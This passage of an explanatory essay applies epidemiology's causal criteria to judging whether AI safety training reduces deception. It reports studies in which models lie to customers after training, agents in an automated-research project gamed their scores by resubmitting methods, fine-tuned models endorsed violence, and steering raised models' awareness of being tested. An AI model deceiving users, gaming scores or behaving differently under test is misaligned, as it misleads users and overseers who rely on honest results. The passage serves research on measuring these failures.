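The strength of an internal intervention is a cleaner measure of dose than the number of training steps, because researchers can vary it in a finished model without changing its parameters. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts to find a direction in a model's internal activity that separates evaluation from ordinary use. They then steered models along it at strengths from −1 to 1, in steps of 0.2 (the range was narrower or wider for some models). At strength 1, the added pattern is as large as the model's average internal activity. A judging model scored each response from 0 to 3, where 0 meant no sign that the model thought it was being tested.

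Steering toward evaluation raised the average score by up to 0.7 in the final 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 0.2 in the final 32-billion-parameter OLMo and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. These are the largest effects at any layer, so they somewhat overstate the effect of steering at a layer chosen in advance. Steering the other way did not consistently lower the score.

The direction may still work both ways despite this one-sided response, because the average scores in these three models were already between 0.03 and 0.07 without steering and had almost no room to fall. For the same reason, doubling the amount of safety training may appear to do nothing if the model fails only 1% of the time without any safety training.

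At high strengths, Qwen3-32B returned empty responses when the researchers steered it at certain layers, and they left these out of the average. The other three models they steered did not break down. An empty response contains neither a mention of a test nor a lie, so careless scoring could have counted the breakdown as an improvement. When testing strong interventions, developers should also report how often the model still gives usable answers.

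Heidari and colleagues repeated the steering at four stages of OLMo's training. They say in their abstract that the effect grew at every stage, but this is true only of the smaller model. In the larger one, the effect was strongest after pretraining alone, shrank after supervised fine-tuning, stayed much the same after preference optimization and grew again in the final reasoning version. This U-shape is hard to interpret because the stages are different treatments, not larger doses of one treatment.

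### Thresholds, plateaus and reversals

A dose-response gradient is some evidence of a causal effect, but the lack of one is poor evidence against it, because an effect may appear only above a certain dose, level off or reverse.

Some thresholds and plateaus result from the scale used to report the effect. Suppose each dose of training lowers the log-odds of deception by 2, starting from a rate of about 98%. The rate then falls to about 88%, 50%, 12% and 2%. A developer who tested only the first dose would see a modest effect, and one who compared the last two rates would see the benefit level off, even though every dose lowered the log-odds by the same amount.

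Reversals have a longer history in work on reward models. A reward model is trained to predict which outputs people prefer, and developers use its scores in reinforcement learning. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as a model is optimized harder for such scores. They used a fixed reward model as the "gold" standard in place of people and trained other reward models, the proxies, on its judgments. They expressed the dose as KL divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. The gold score first rose with the square root of this divergence and then fell, a pattern known as over-optimization.

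The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline at high divergence for direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on two doses at once, the divergence *K* and the number *M* of comparisons used to train the reward model. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward can be at most

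σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true reward among possible responses, and *p* is the share of them relevant to a given prompt. The square root appears because the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log *n*). More optimization is like choosing from more draws, but a limited number of comparisons is enough to identify good responses only among a limited number of draws. Optimization beyond that point selects for errors in the proxy.

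In their experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and the proxies were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log *M* explained 99% of the variation in peak gain, while a straight line explained only 57%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises the square root of log *M* by only 40%, and going from 10,000 to 20,000 raises it by less than 4%. A developer who tested only 10,000 and 20,000 comparisons would probably see no difference and might wrongly conclude that preference data had no effect.

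*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, true reward changes direction at most once as optimization of a proxy increases. True reward that rises at low doses may therefore still fall at higher ones. Where those conditions hold, a developer who has seen true reward rise and then begin to fall should not expect more of the same optimization to restore it.

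The most serious difficulty for Hill's argument is that the proxy score keeps improving during over-optimization, even after true quality has begun to fall. A developer who plots that score against the amount of training will still see a smooth gradient. The same could happen with a test for deception if each additional dose of training made the model a little better at recognizing the test, so a gradient in the score does not show that honesty improves.

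### How much credit a gradient deserves

Epidemiologists disagree about how strongly a dose-response gradient supports a causal claim. GRADE, the most widely used system for rating medical evidence, has four levels of certainty. Randomized trials start at the highest level and observational studies usually start two levels lower. Shimonovich and colleagues explain that reviewers can raise observational evidence by one level for a large effect, two for a very large one, and one for a dose-response gradient. They argue that confounding can easily produce gradients, so a gradient may be weaker evidence than many people think.

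In their running example, overcrowding leads people to drink more alcohol and also causes tuberculosis. If people in the most crowded homes drink the most, tuberculosis will rise steadily with drinking even if alcohol is harmless. The same pattern could appear across AI companies. Suppose three companies devote 1%, 5% and 20% of their later training data to safety, and their models deceive in 20%, 12% and 6% of tests. If the companies with more safety data also build more capable models, the difference in capability could produce this gradient even if the safety data did nothing.

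The newer *GRADE guidance 38*, by Murad, Verbeek and colleagues, partly accepts the objection. It tells reviewers to decide first whether a gradient is credible. The most important of its five checks are whether the analysis was sound and whether confounding caused the gradient. Even a credible gradient raises the certainty rating by only one level, because some confounding may remain. For released models, reviewers should check whether those with more safety training are also more capable, trained with more compute and released later. If they are, as is probably true across companies, the gradient should not raise the rating.

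When a developer gives copies of one checkpoint 0, 100, 500 or 2,000 safety examples, the objection no longer applies. But this is already an experiment, so the gradient mainly helps find mistakes. Suppose the copies given safety examples also went through a different data-processing program, which accidentally made them less deceptive. Deception would then drop between 0 and 100 examples and stay level afterward. A steady decline would be better explained by the safety examples.

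Testing several doses also gives some protection against chance results, even with only one run per dose. If the training has no effect, two runs at different doses will fall in the predicted order half the time, while five runs at five doses will do so only once in 120 times.

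## Consistency: whether repeated results are independent

A dose-response gradient comes from a single experiment, so a mistake in the design can affect every dose. Hill's consideration of consistency helps against such mistakes because it requires different people to observe the association in different circumstances, although their studies can still agree because they share a mistake. In modern causal inference, "consistency" instead means that researchers have defined a treatment precisely enough for it to have one effect. "Safety training" is not defined that precisely, so two studies of it can disagree without either being wrong.

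### One name for several treatments

The modern requirement is the rule that Ding illustrated with body mass index, that a treatment must have no hidden versions with different effects. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* writes it as

Yᵢ = Yᵢ(t) if Tᵢ = t

Tᵢ is the treatment that patient i received, Yᵢ is the patient's outcome, and Yᵢ(t) is the outcome the patient would have under treatment t. The equation Yᵢ = Yᵢ(Tᵢ) holds only if the way doctors deliver the treatment makes no difference to the outcome. According to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, versions of a treatment may differ as long as the differences do not meaningfully change its effect.

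Versions of safety training can differ even in the direction of their effect. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, among the most familiar versions, made a model much less honest. The model, Llama-3-8B, played a shopping assistant for a user who wanted a certain feature. The assistant had private information about the cheapest product that confirmed the feature, ruled it out or left it open. The training rewarded immediate user satisfaction. Afterward, the assistant claimed that the product had the feature in 84.5% of the cases where it could not know, up from 20.9%. Where its information ruled the feature out, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

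Liang and colleagues also measured whether the model's claims followed its own beliefs. They estimated the probability *p* that the model gave to a statement by asking it a multiple-choice question, and recorded its claim to the user as *y* (1 for true, 0 for false). Their "Bullshit Index" is

index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

An index near 1 means that the model's claims have little to do with its beliefs. The index rose by 0.285 with training (95% interval 0.216 to 0.355), so the model had apparently stopped reporting what it believed, rather than become confused about the products. A model that always claimed the opposite of its beliefs would score 0, just as an honest model would, so the researchers also check the sign of the correlation.

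Even one version of training can have opposite effects on different tasks. Abdulhai and colleagues compared two plain pretrained Llama models with the versions that Meta had tuned to follow instructions. These are their scores for belief misalignment, where a higher score means that the conversation misled the listener more:

| Task | 8B, plain | 8B, tuned | 70B, plain | 70B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
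| Persuading a buyer to view a house | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Asking for a donation | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Bargaining over items | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The tuned models misled patients and donors less but house buyers more. The plain 8B model scored 0.37 on the house task in this comparison and 0.42 in the same paper's reinforcement learning experiment, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that tuning reduces deception in cooperative tasks and often increases it in strategic ones, a group in which they include bargaining. Their bargaining figures do not fit this explanation, since the smaller model's score halved and the larger one's did not change.

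The researchers behind *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* tried five recipes that were all meant to make Llama-3.1-8B more honest with customers. The recipes differed in the training method and in what counted as a good dialogue:

| Method | What counted as good | Change in the lie rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The customer got what they were owed | −11 points (−18 to −3) |
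| Direct preference optimization | The customer got what they were owed | −5 points (−14 to +2) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The judge found no lie | −2 points (−11 to +6) |
| Direct preference optimization | The judge found no lie | −1 point (−10 to +7) |
| Online reinforcement learning | The customer got what they were owed | −2 points (−10 to +6) |

Only the first recipe had a clear effect. Trying five recipes gives chance five opportunities to produce such a result, but this is probably not what happened. The interval implies that a useless recipe would do this well or better, in either direction, about 0.4% of the time. Multiplying by five to allow for the five attempts still gives only 2%. (As before, this covers chance between dialogues and not between training runs.)

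The recipes rank differently when judged by how often a lie succeeds, which in most cases means that the customer does not notice it and fails to get what they are owed. In dialogues where the agent had no incentive to lie, preference optimization based on the customer's outcome lowered the success rate from 48% to 16%, while supervised fine-tuning on dialogues without lies raised it from 41% to 76%, even though that recipe was meant to promote honesty.

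A verdict therefore has to specify the recipe, and usually the model and the outcome as well. In medicine, this requirement can rule out important claims. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that if only well-specified interventions count as causes, researchers can no longer say that obesity causes deaths, because people can lose weight in many ways. The objection has less force for AI training, because a developer who has trained a model ran a particular recipe and can describe it, whereas nobody knows exactly how each person in a survey reached their weight.

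Some of the disagreement between results comes from differences in the training recipes. Liang and colleagues rewarded a model for pleasing the customer immediately, which it can do by making a false claim. The recipe that worked in KnownLieBench selected dialogues in which the customer received the refund or other remedy, and false claims make that outcome less likely. These results do not contradict each other, and their average would not describe the effect of either recipe.

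### Errors that every repetition shares

Several teams may test the same recipe and get the same result because they share a mistake. In Hill's example, a study asks ulcer and hernia patients whether they had a domestic crisis shortly before surgery. People may postpone a hernia operation during a crisis, but not ulcer surgery, so the hernia patients may report fewer crises even if crises don't cause ulcers. A larger sample or a more careful interviewer would not remove that error. Hill found it "somewhat paradoxical" that exact repetition may add little, while a different finding from a different inquiry does not necessarily refute the first.

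One can put a number on how little exact repetition adds. Let *s* be the typical size of the error that is new in each study, such as chance between training runs, and *b* the typical size of the error that all the studies share. If the two are independent, the typical error in the average of *n* studies is

√(b² + s²/n)

If each study has a typical independent error of 6 points and all the studies share a typical error of 4 points, the typical total error is 7.2 points for one study and 4.4 for the average of ten. For the average of a hundred it is still slightly more than 4, so the last ninety studies reduce it by less than half a point. Only a study with a different source of error can reduce the shared error.

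#### The same base models

Liang and colleagues, Abdulhai and colleagues and the KnownLieBench team all trained versions of Meta's Llama with about 8 billion parameters. Researchers choose these models because anyone can download them and they are cheap to train. But if something peculiar to Llama makes it respond to a training recipe, three successful experiments would mostly be evidence about Llama.

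Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used a wider range of models. They had AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, develop training methods against ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. The agents worked on five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, one model for each failure, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

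share closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. If a method closes half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, its geometric mean is zero, so a method had to improve results on every test to succeed. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents never saw. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. For deception, the larger model was 4.5 times the size of the original, Gemma-2-2B.

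A side effect in the same experiments shows why independence matters when counting results. The winning methods lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, for all ten failures. Each drop was small enough to be chance, but if drops and gains were equally likely, ten independent results would all be drops only once in 1,024 tries. These ten were not independent, because they involved only five starting models and the same 200 prompts. Five independent results would all be drops once in 32 tries, which is much weaker evidence. If the drop is real, it matters for deception because the tests pressured the model to lie, and a model that follows instructions less well may resist such pressure without having become more honest.

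#### The same grader and the same scenarios

In KnownLieBench, GPT-5.1 judged whether each dialogue contained a lie. For two of the five recipes, it had also chosen which dialogues to train on. If it missed some kind of lie, models trained with those recipes would keep telling it and the test would not detect it. The recipe that clearly worked avoided this problem because it selected dialogues by whether the customer got the remedy. Abdulhai and colleagues ran a greater risk because they rewarded low belief misalignment and then measured success with the same metric.

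Chen and colleagues ran additional audits in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new situations and judged the results. Claude Opus 4.8 had designed the training methods, and another copy of Opus 4.8 had checked them for rule-breaking. Both models come from the same company and may share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated graders.

Comparing a grader with people is useful only if the people agree with one another. Liang and colleagues checked their grader, o3-mini, against two groups of 1,200 and 300 participants. It matched the majority in 70–90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the people agreed. But agreement among the participants was generally poor (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so in the less clear cases neither the grader nor the majority is a reliable standard.

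Tests that look different can also share their scenarios. When the automated researchers of Chen and colleagues optimized for a single benchmark, the result did not generalize, so the main experiments used several. The final test for deception came from a separate benchmark chosen to measure the same thing, lying under pressure. Success on it does not show that the method would stop a model from lying when instructed to. For power-seeking, the final test used different games from the same benchmark.

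#### Training data from one model

Developers often use one model to write training examples for another. Cloud and colleagues discovered that the second model can pick up the first model's preferences from examples unrelated to them, which they call subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They prompted a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, actor or politician and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed badly formatted answers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, the "student", on 10,000 of the rest. They also trained a control student on lists from a teacher that hadn't been given the prompt.

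With Qwen2.5-7B, the student of a teacher prompted to love Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. The numbers contain no obvious sign of such a preference. A simple classifier scored only 0.53 at distinguishing a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones, where 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose three teams fine-tune their models on honest dialogues written by the same model, and all three report less deception. The content of the dialogues may have caused this, or the fine-tuned models may have absorbed something else from the model that wrote them. Using different base models was once a plausible safeguard, because Cloud and colleagues had failed to transmit preferences between models with different starting parameters. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the model that writes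 the data and the model trained on it need not share starting parameters, pretraining data, size or architecture. A better check is to have an unrelated model, or people, write a second set of dialogues. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by prohibiting training data from stronger models, and 74% of the methods used text that the target model had produced.

#### Unpublished failures

Results can also agree because conflicting ones go unreported. Shimonovich and colleagues describe publication bias as the tendency for positive or exciting results to be published more often. In a hypothetical example, 150 teams each test a training recipe that has no effect on deception, and each result has a standard error of 3 points. The best of the 150 recipes will, on average, appear to reduce deception by about 8 points. If only the few teams with the best results publish, readers will see several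 consistent reports of reduced deception, even though none of the recipes works.

The same can happen inside one project. Chen and colleagues scored roughly 150 methods per failure and warn that the best score is therefore too high. They could correct for this because they had kept a separate test. They also monitored the agents for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A human researcher who reruns an evaluation until the result looks good is doing the same thing, and usually nobody is monitoring for it. The KnownLieBench paper is more informative than most because it reports all five honesty recipes, including the four without a clear effect.

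### When an effect is missing in another model

A training recipe may work in one model and fail in another because some relevant condition differs. Shimonovich and colleagues give the example that drinking may have a different effect on tuberculosis in a population with a high rate of HIV, because HIV, like alcohol, weakens immunity. Such a difference limits how far a result generalizes, but it is not evidence against the effect in the population where researchers first found it. Unexplained disagreement is more worrying, and it lowers the certainty of the evidence under the GRADE system. GRADE does not raise certainty when studies agree, because they may share a bias.

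Subliminal learning is an example of results that disagree without explanation. van der Weijden and colleagues found a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral, using the same procedure and five seeds. This leaves the Qwen result intact but contradicts the claim that models in general learn this way. The researchers suspect differences in the models' earlier training, prompt formats or how the fine-tuning proceeded, but did not test these ideas.

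Such guesses need testing, because even a sensible one can be wrong. The same researchers expected shorter numbers to transmit less of a preference, since a single digit leaves less room for hidden information, but the effect became stronger. To explain why Ministral differs, someone would have to show that changing the suspected feature in Ministral makes the effect appear, or that removing it from Qwen makes the effect disappear. Without such a test, nobody can predict whether a fourth model will show the effect.

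An effect can also reverse between behaviors. Africa and Mani found that training models to agree with themselves reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy. Their explanation is that this training strengthens whichever behaviors are already stable and suppresses the brittle ones. An advantage of this explanation is that others can test it on a new behavior. They also advise developers to check for failures again after such training, especially with a model of a different size.

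Sometimes two studies only seem to disagree. The best KnownLieBench recipe had a clear effect in Llama (−11 points) and no clear effect in Qwen3.5-27B (−3 points). The recipe may still work equally well in both models, because the 8-point difference between the effects has a 95% interval of roughly −10 to +26.

### What an informative replication would change

A useful replication tests the same claim but changes whatever might have produced the original result even if the claim were false. For the KnownLieBench recipe, another team could select dialogues by the same rule but start from a model unrelated to Llama, write new customer situations, and use people or an unrelated model as the grader. The team should also train with more than two seeds.

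If a team changes everything at once and the result recurs, it has ruled out several errors together, but if the result does not recur, nobody will know which change mattered. Testing every combination avoids this. Two base models and two graders make four combinations, but the team has to train only two sets of models, because both graders can score the same transcripts. Regrading old transcripts takes so few resources that developers could do it for almost any published result. The team should also fix its method in advance. Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper on its method before training and did not let it revise the paper once the results were known.

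Outside researchers often cannot run such replications on a commercial model. Cloud and colleagues ran their main experiments by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 through OpenAI, which no longer offers that option. So van der Weijden and colleagues could repeat only the part of the study that used open models, and they caution that any discrepancy with the main results might come from the difference in models.

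Chen and colleagues' most ambitious experiment is even harder to repeat. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and gave the checkpoint an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The code for the experiments on open models is public, but only Anthropic has the Opus checkpoint. A second team at Anthropic could repeat the work, but it would probably use the same training software and graders. An outside team would provide better evidence if Anthropic let it train from the checkpoint and choose its own tests.

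Evidence from one laboratory can still be convincing. Hill was convinced by evidence from a single nickel refinery, partly because of the specificity of the association.

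## Specificity: narrow effects, broad effects and negative controls

At the nickel refinery, only two cancers were unusually common, and only among men who worked in the chemical processes. A confounder such as poverty would probably have raised deaths from many causes throughout the refinery, so a narrow association like this one is hard to attribute to a confounder.

Hill warned that, before anyone knew about bacteria, insisting on specificity could have led people to wrongly rule out milk as a cause of several diseases. He also accepted specificity as a matter of degree. If smokers died of other causes 10–50% more often than non-smokers, but of lung cancer 900–1,000% more often, he would still call the link with lung cancer specific.

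Many later epidemiologists reject specificity as a general rule. Miao (2025), in *Leveraging specificity for causal inference in observational studies*, cites several who consider it misleading and without logical basis, because most causes have several effects and most diseases have several causes. Shimonovich and colleagues point out that a strict one-to-one link requires a cause that is both necessary and sufficient for the disease, which is rare.

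Some effects look broad because the cause is described too crudely. *Applying the Bradford Hill criteria in the 21st century* notes that researchers in Hill's day often used a job or an address as a stand-in for the real exposure. Miao explains that tobacco smoke is a mixture of over 7,000 chemicals, some of which have been linked to lung cancer and others to bladder cancer. "Safety training" may also be a mixture, in which examples of refusal have one effect and examples of honesty another.

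### A test based on limits to causes and effects

Miao replaces Hill's rule with a weaker assumption, that each outcome has a limited number of causes and each cause a limited number of effects. The method is for observational data, so among AI models it would suit comparisons of released models. Suppose these models differ in several training practices, and a hidden trait, such as the developer's resources, affects both the practices and the test scores. For any practice and any score,

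observed association = causal effect + (link from trait to practice × link from trait to score)

Suppose honesty training has an association of −12 with deception and +6 with mathematics scores, while the amount of French text in the training data has an association of −4 with deception and +4 with mathematics. If honesty training does not affect mathematics, and French text affects neither score, these last three associations come entirely from the hidden trait. They then reveal how much of the −12 the trait produces:

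6 × (−4) ÷ 4 = −6

Confounding would explain half of the association, and the other half would be causal.

Researchers may not know which practices and scores meet these conditions. Miao tries every combination and assumes only that enough of them do. With five practices and nine scores, pairing each of the four practices other than honesty training with each of the eight scores other than deception gives 32 estimates of the confounding. If at most one practice affects deception, and honesty training and any other single practice together affect at most four of the scores, then at least (4 − 1) × (8 − 4) = 12 of the estimates must equal the observed association, apart from sampling error, when honesty training has no effect on deception. At most 20 can then be smaller than the association. If 25 are smaller, the association is too large for shared confounding to explain.

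An association can also be smaller than confounding alone would produce. If 25 of the negative-control estimates are larger than the association, something must be canceling part of the confounding, possibly a causal effect. This comparison could reveal a real benefit of safety training among models whose greater capability makes them more sycophantic.

Miao used the method to look for effects of 17 genes on obesity-related traits in 248 mice, and found far fewer effects than ordinary regression did. The method would be harder to apply to language models because researchers often have only a few dozen models to compare. It also assumes that safety training does not affect many outcomes, whereas developers want it to.

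### Why a narrow effect is bad news for safety training

In a forked run, specificity is no longer needed to rule out confounding. The training caused the effect, whether narrow or broad, and the effect's breadth indicates what the model learned.

Suppose one developer's honesty training lowers lying about refunds from 50% to 10%, but lying about anything else only from 50% to 48%. Another developer's training lowers lying on every subject from 50% to 30%. The first has the more impressive result on refunds and, by Hill's reasoning, the more specific one. But if the training examples were also about refunds, the model has probably learned how to handle refunds. The second result is better evidence of a reduced tendency to deceive. (Anthropic's training against blackmail used both narrow and broad datasets.)

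Hill's preference for narrow effects therefore reverses, but only for the behavior the training is supposed to change. Training meant to reduce deception should reduce many kinds of it without affecting unrelated abilities. If mathematics scores also fall sharply, the training may simply have damaged the model.

### Emergent misalignment: a narrow cause with broad effects

The best-known example of narrow training with broad effects is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow, harmful task makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity in response to prompts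 unrelated to programming.

The rate depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that it was about 20% on eight questions the original researchers had picked afterward for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

By Hill's reasoning, the breadth of the effect would be evidence against the code as its cause. The two comparison arms provided better evidence. Models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that users had asked for, showed no misalignment on the standard questions, so further training on code was not enough to cause it.

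In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers with three random seeds. Training on either kind of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, measured on 44 test prompts, while training on correct answers did not. Reinforcement learning that rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers had a similar effect.

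Training on insecure code affects some models much less than others. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23 percentage points. They then trained twelve open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, became more misaligned than their secure-code copies with both seeds. Three others did so with only one seed.

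Bad advice seems to trigger more misalignment than insecure code, based on the OpenAI team's results. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material gave misaligned answers to 27%, 35% and 27% of prompts from other fields.

The broad effect can also appear later than the narrow one. In a run with one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding task by step 8 of 40, before Schreiber and Goldstein could detect more misalignment than in the copy trained on secure code. Their test could have missed a small effect. Still, if safety training behaves the same way, a developer who tests for broad effects at an early checkpoint could underestimate how far they will eventually spread.

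Domingues and colleagues offer a better way to measure breadth, a benchmark of 3,202 test items that scores eight behaviors separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. For each fine-tuned model, they remove the items on the same subject as its training data, so a model trained on insecure code is not scored on requests for malware. Across eight open models and thirteen datasets, they found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. A developer testing the effects of safety training could likewise remove every test item that shares a subject with the training examples, then report each kind of deception separately.

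### Sham training

Shimonovich and colleagues suggest that negative controls may be more useful than specificity. A negative control is an outcome or a treatment for which researchers expect no effect. Epidemiologists use negative controls to detect confounding. In a forked run, researchers can use them to tell whether an improvement came from the safety content or from something else about the training.

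The negative control for a treatment is sham training, the equivalent of a placebo. The developer trains another copy of the checkpoint with the same settings and number of tokens, but without safety content. If deception falls just as much in this copy, almost any further training might have worked.

Researchers cannot assume that harmless training leaves behavior unchanged. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular tastes in art and music, and separately on harmless answers that mentioned excrement. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned in the art and music model and 4.5% in the excrement model. An earlier study had reported 4.0% after training on harmful code. Without the harmless comparison, a reader might attribute all of that 4.0% to the harmful content. The figures are only roughly comparable, however, because the rate for the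 same answers from the art and music model ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the grader and on how the researchers treated borderline scores.

Fine-tuning on good answers can also cause broad misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted online. The most popular answers caused broad misalignment, although the least popular ones caused more. Some of this misalignment may come from general damage that fine-tuning does to the model. When the OpenAI team trained on human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with.

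Domingues and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no misalignment in their control models, trained on the same prompts as the misaligned models but with good answers. Their gentler training may be part of the reason. They made one pass through the data, while Gupta and colleagues made three, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) ten times as high.

Training on harmless examples can also improve a model. The OpenAI team fine-tuned a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. After 200 harmless examples, its measured misalignment had disappeared. A researcher who had used 200 honesty examples instead might have attributed the improvement to their honesty content.

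A developer therefore needs an untouched copy as well as a sham one. Comparing the treated copy with the untouched one gives the effect of the whole training stage, and comparing it with the sham one gives the effect of the stage's safety content.

#### Designing the sham

Sham training rules out more alternative explanations the more closely it resembles the real training. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026), a model learns to copy another model's choices. The control model gets the same prompts in the same order and the same number of updates, but with the choices shuffled among the prompts. In a stricter version, each word also appears equally often in both sets of choices. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) uses a similar sham for training a model to repair its own code, pairing error messages with the wrong tasks.

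Shuffling the answers would not work for honesty training. "You are owed a refund" is true for some customers and false for others, so the shuffled dataset would contain many false answers. A better sham would use dialogues of the same length, written by the same model, in which the agent has no reason to lie, such as when a customer asks about opening hours. The subjects would still differ somewhat, and the developer could check whether this matters by training another copy on a different set of harmless dialogues.

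### Outcomes that should not change

A negative control outcome is one that the safety training should not change, such as mathematics scores or the share of harmless requests that the model answers. These outcomes matter because training can reduce deception by making a model less capable rather than more honest. To lie successfully about a refund, for example, an agent has to understand the rules, notice what it could gain and keep its story consistent.

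A model that refuses more will also deceive less, because

deception rate over all prompts = share of prompts answered × deception rate among answers

Suppose a model answers every prompt and deceives in 20% of its answers. If training makes it refuse half of the prompts at random, it deceives on only 10% of all prompts, although it still deceives in 20% of its answers.

Domingues and colleagues therefore exclude refusals when scoring deception, but include them when scoring dangerous content, where a refusal is the right response. Excluding refusals can also mislead, because if the model now refuses mainly the prompts on which it used to lie, the deception rate among its remaining answers will fall even if it would still lie whenever it answered those prompts. Developers should report the refusal rate, and the deception rate both with and without refusals.

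A control outcome must also be one that the training wouldn't be expected to affect. A model trained to admit uncertainty may leave some mathematics questions unanswered, which lowers its score without any loss of ability. The developer could check whether this explains a lower score by telling the model to guess when unsure.

The test must also be large enough to detect damage. Suppose that the treated and untouched copies each answer 200 mathematics questions and get about 80% right. If their errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is

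√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

The test could then show no difference even if the real loss were as large as about 8 points, so a result of "no significant change" is weak evidence that nothing was damaged.

#### Controls for the deception test

The deception test needs its own negative controls, meaning false statements that deceive nobody. Gupta and colleagues ran such controls on two probes, small classifiers meant to detect deception from a model's internal activity. When the model was openly sarcastic, played a game called "Wrong Answers Only" or recited an actor's line, the probes labeled 87–100% of its responses deceptive. A developer who used one of these probes to measure progress could have mistaken a drop in playfulness after training for a gain in honesty.

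### Reading three arms together

The table below gives five hypothetical results of an experiment with an untouched, a sham and a treated arm. Each cell lists the values for the three arms in that order. We assume that the developer ran enough seeds and tests for the larger differences to be reliable.

| What probably happened | Deceptive answers, out of all prompts | Mathematics score | Harmless requests answered |
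|---|---|---|---|
| The safety content reduced deception | 20% / 19% / 8% | 80% / 79% / 79% | 97% / 97% / 96% |
| Any further training would have done it | 20% / 9% / 8% | 80% / 79% / 79% | 97% / 96% / 96% |
| The safety content damaged the model | 20% / 19% / 8% | 80% / 79% / 58% | 97% / 97% / 95% |
| The model refuses more | 20% / 19% / 8% | 80% / 79% / 79% | 97% / 97% / 55% |
| The safety content offset harm from further training | 20% / 29% / 20% | 80% / 79% / 79% | 97% / 97% / 96% |

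A developer who compared only the treated and untouched copies on deception would see the same fall, from 20% to 8%, in the first four cases. The developer needs the sham arm to identify the case where any further training would have worked, and the two other outcomes to detect damage and refusal.

Damage or refusal may not explain the whole fall in deception, because a model can become both less capable and more honest. To estimate how much the damage contributes, the developer could weaken another copy, for example by training it on poor mathematics answers, until its mathematics score also fell to 58%. If that copy still deceived in 18% of its answers, lost ability would probably explain little of the fall to 8%.

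When the safety content offsets harm from the rest of the training, its benefit is visible only in a comparison with the sham arm, because deception would have risen to 29% without the safety content. The safety content is worth keeping if the developer needs the rest of the training, but skipping the whole stage would keep deception equally low.

A model that had learned to recognize tests could produce even the most favorable result in the table, because recognizing tests need not change its answers to mathematics problems or harmless requests.

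### How often researchers use these controls

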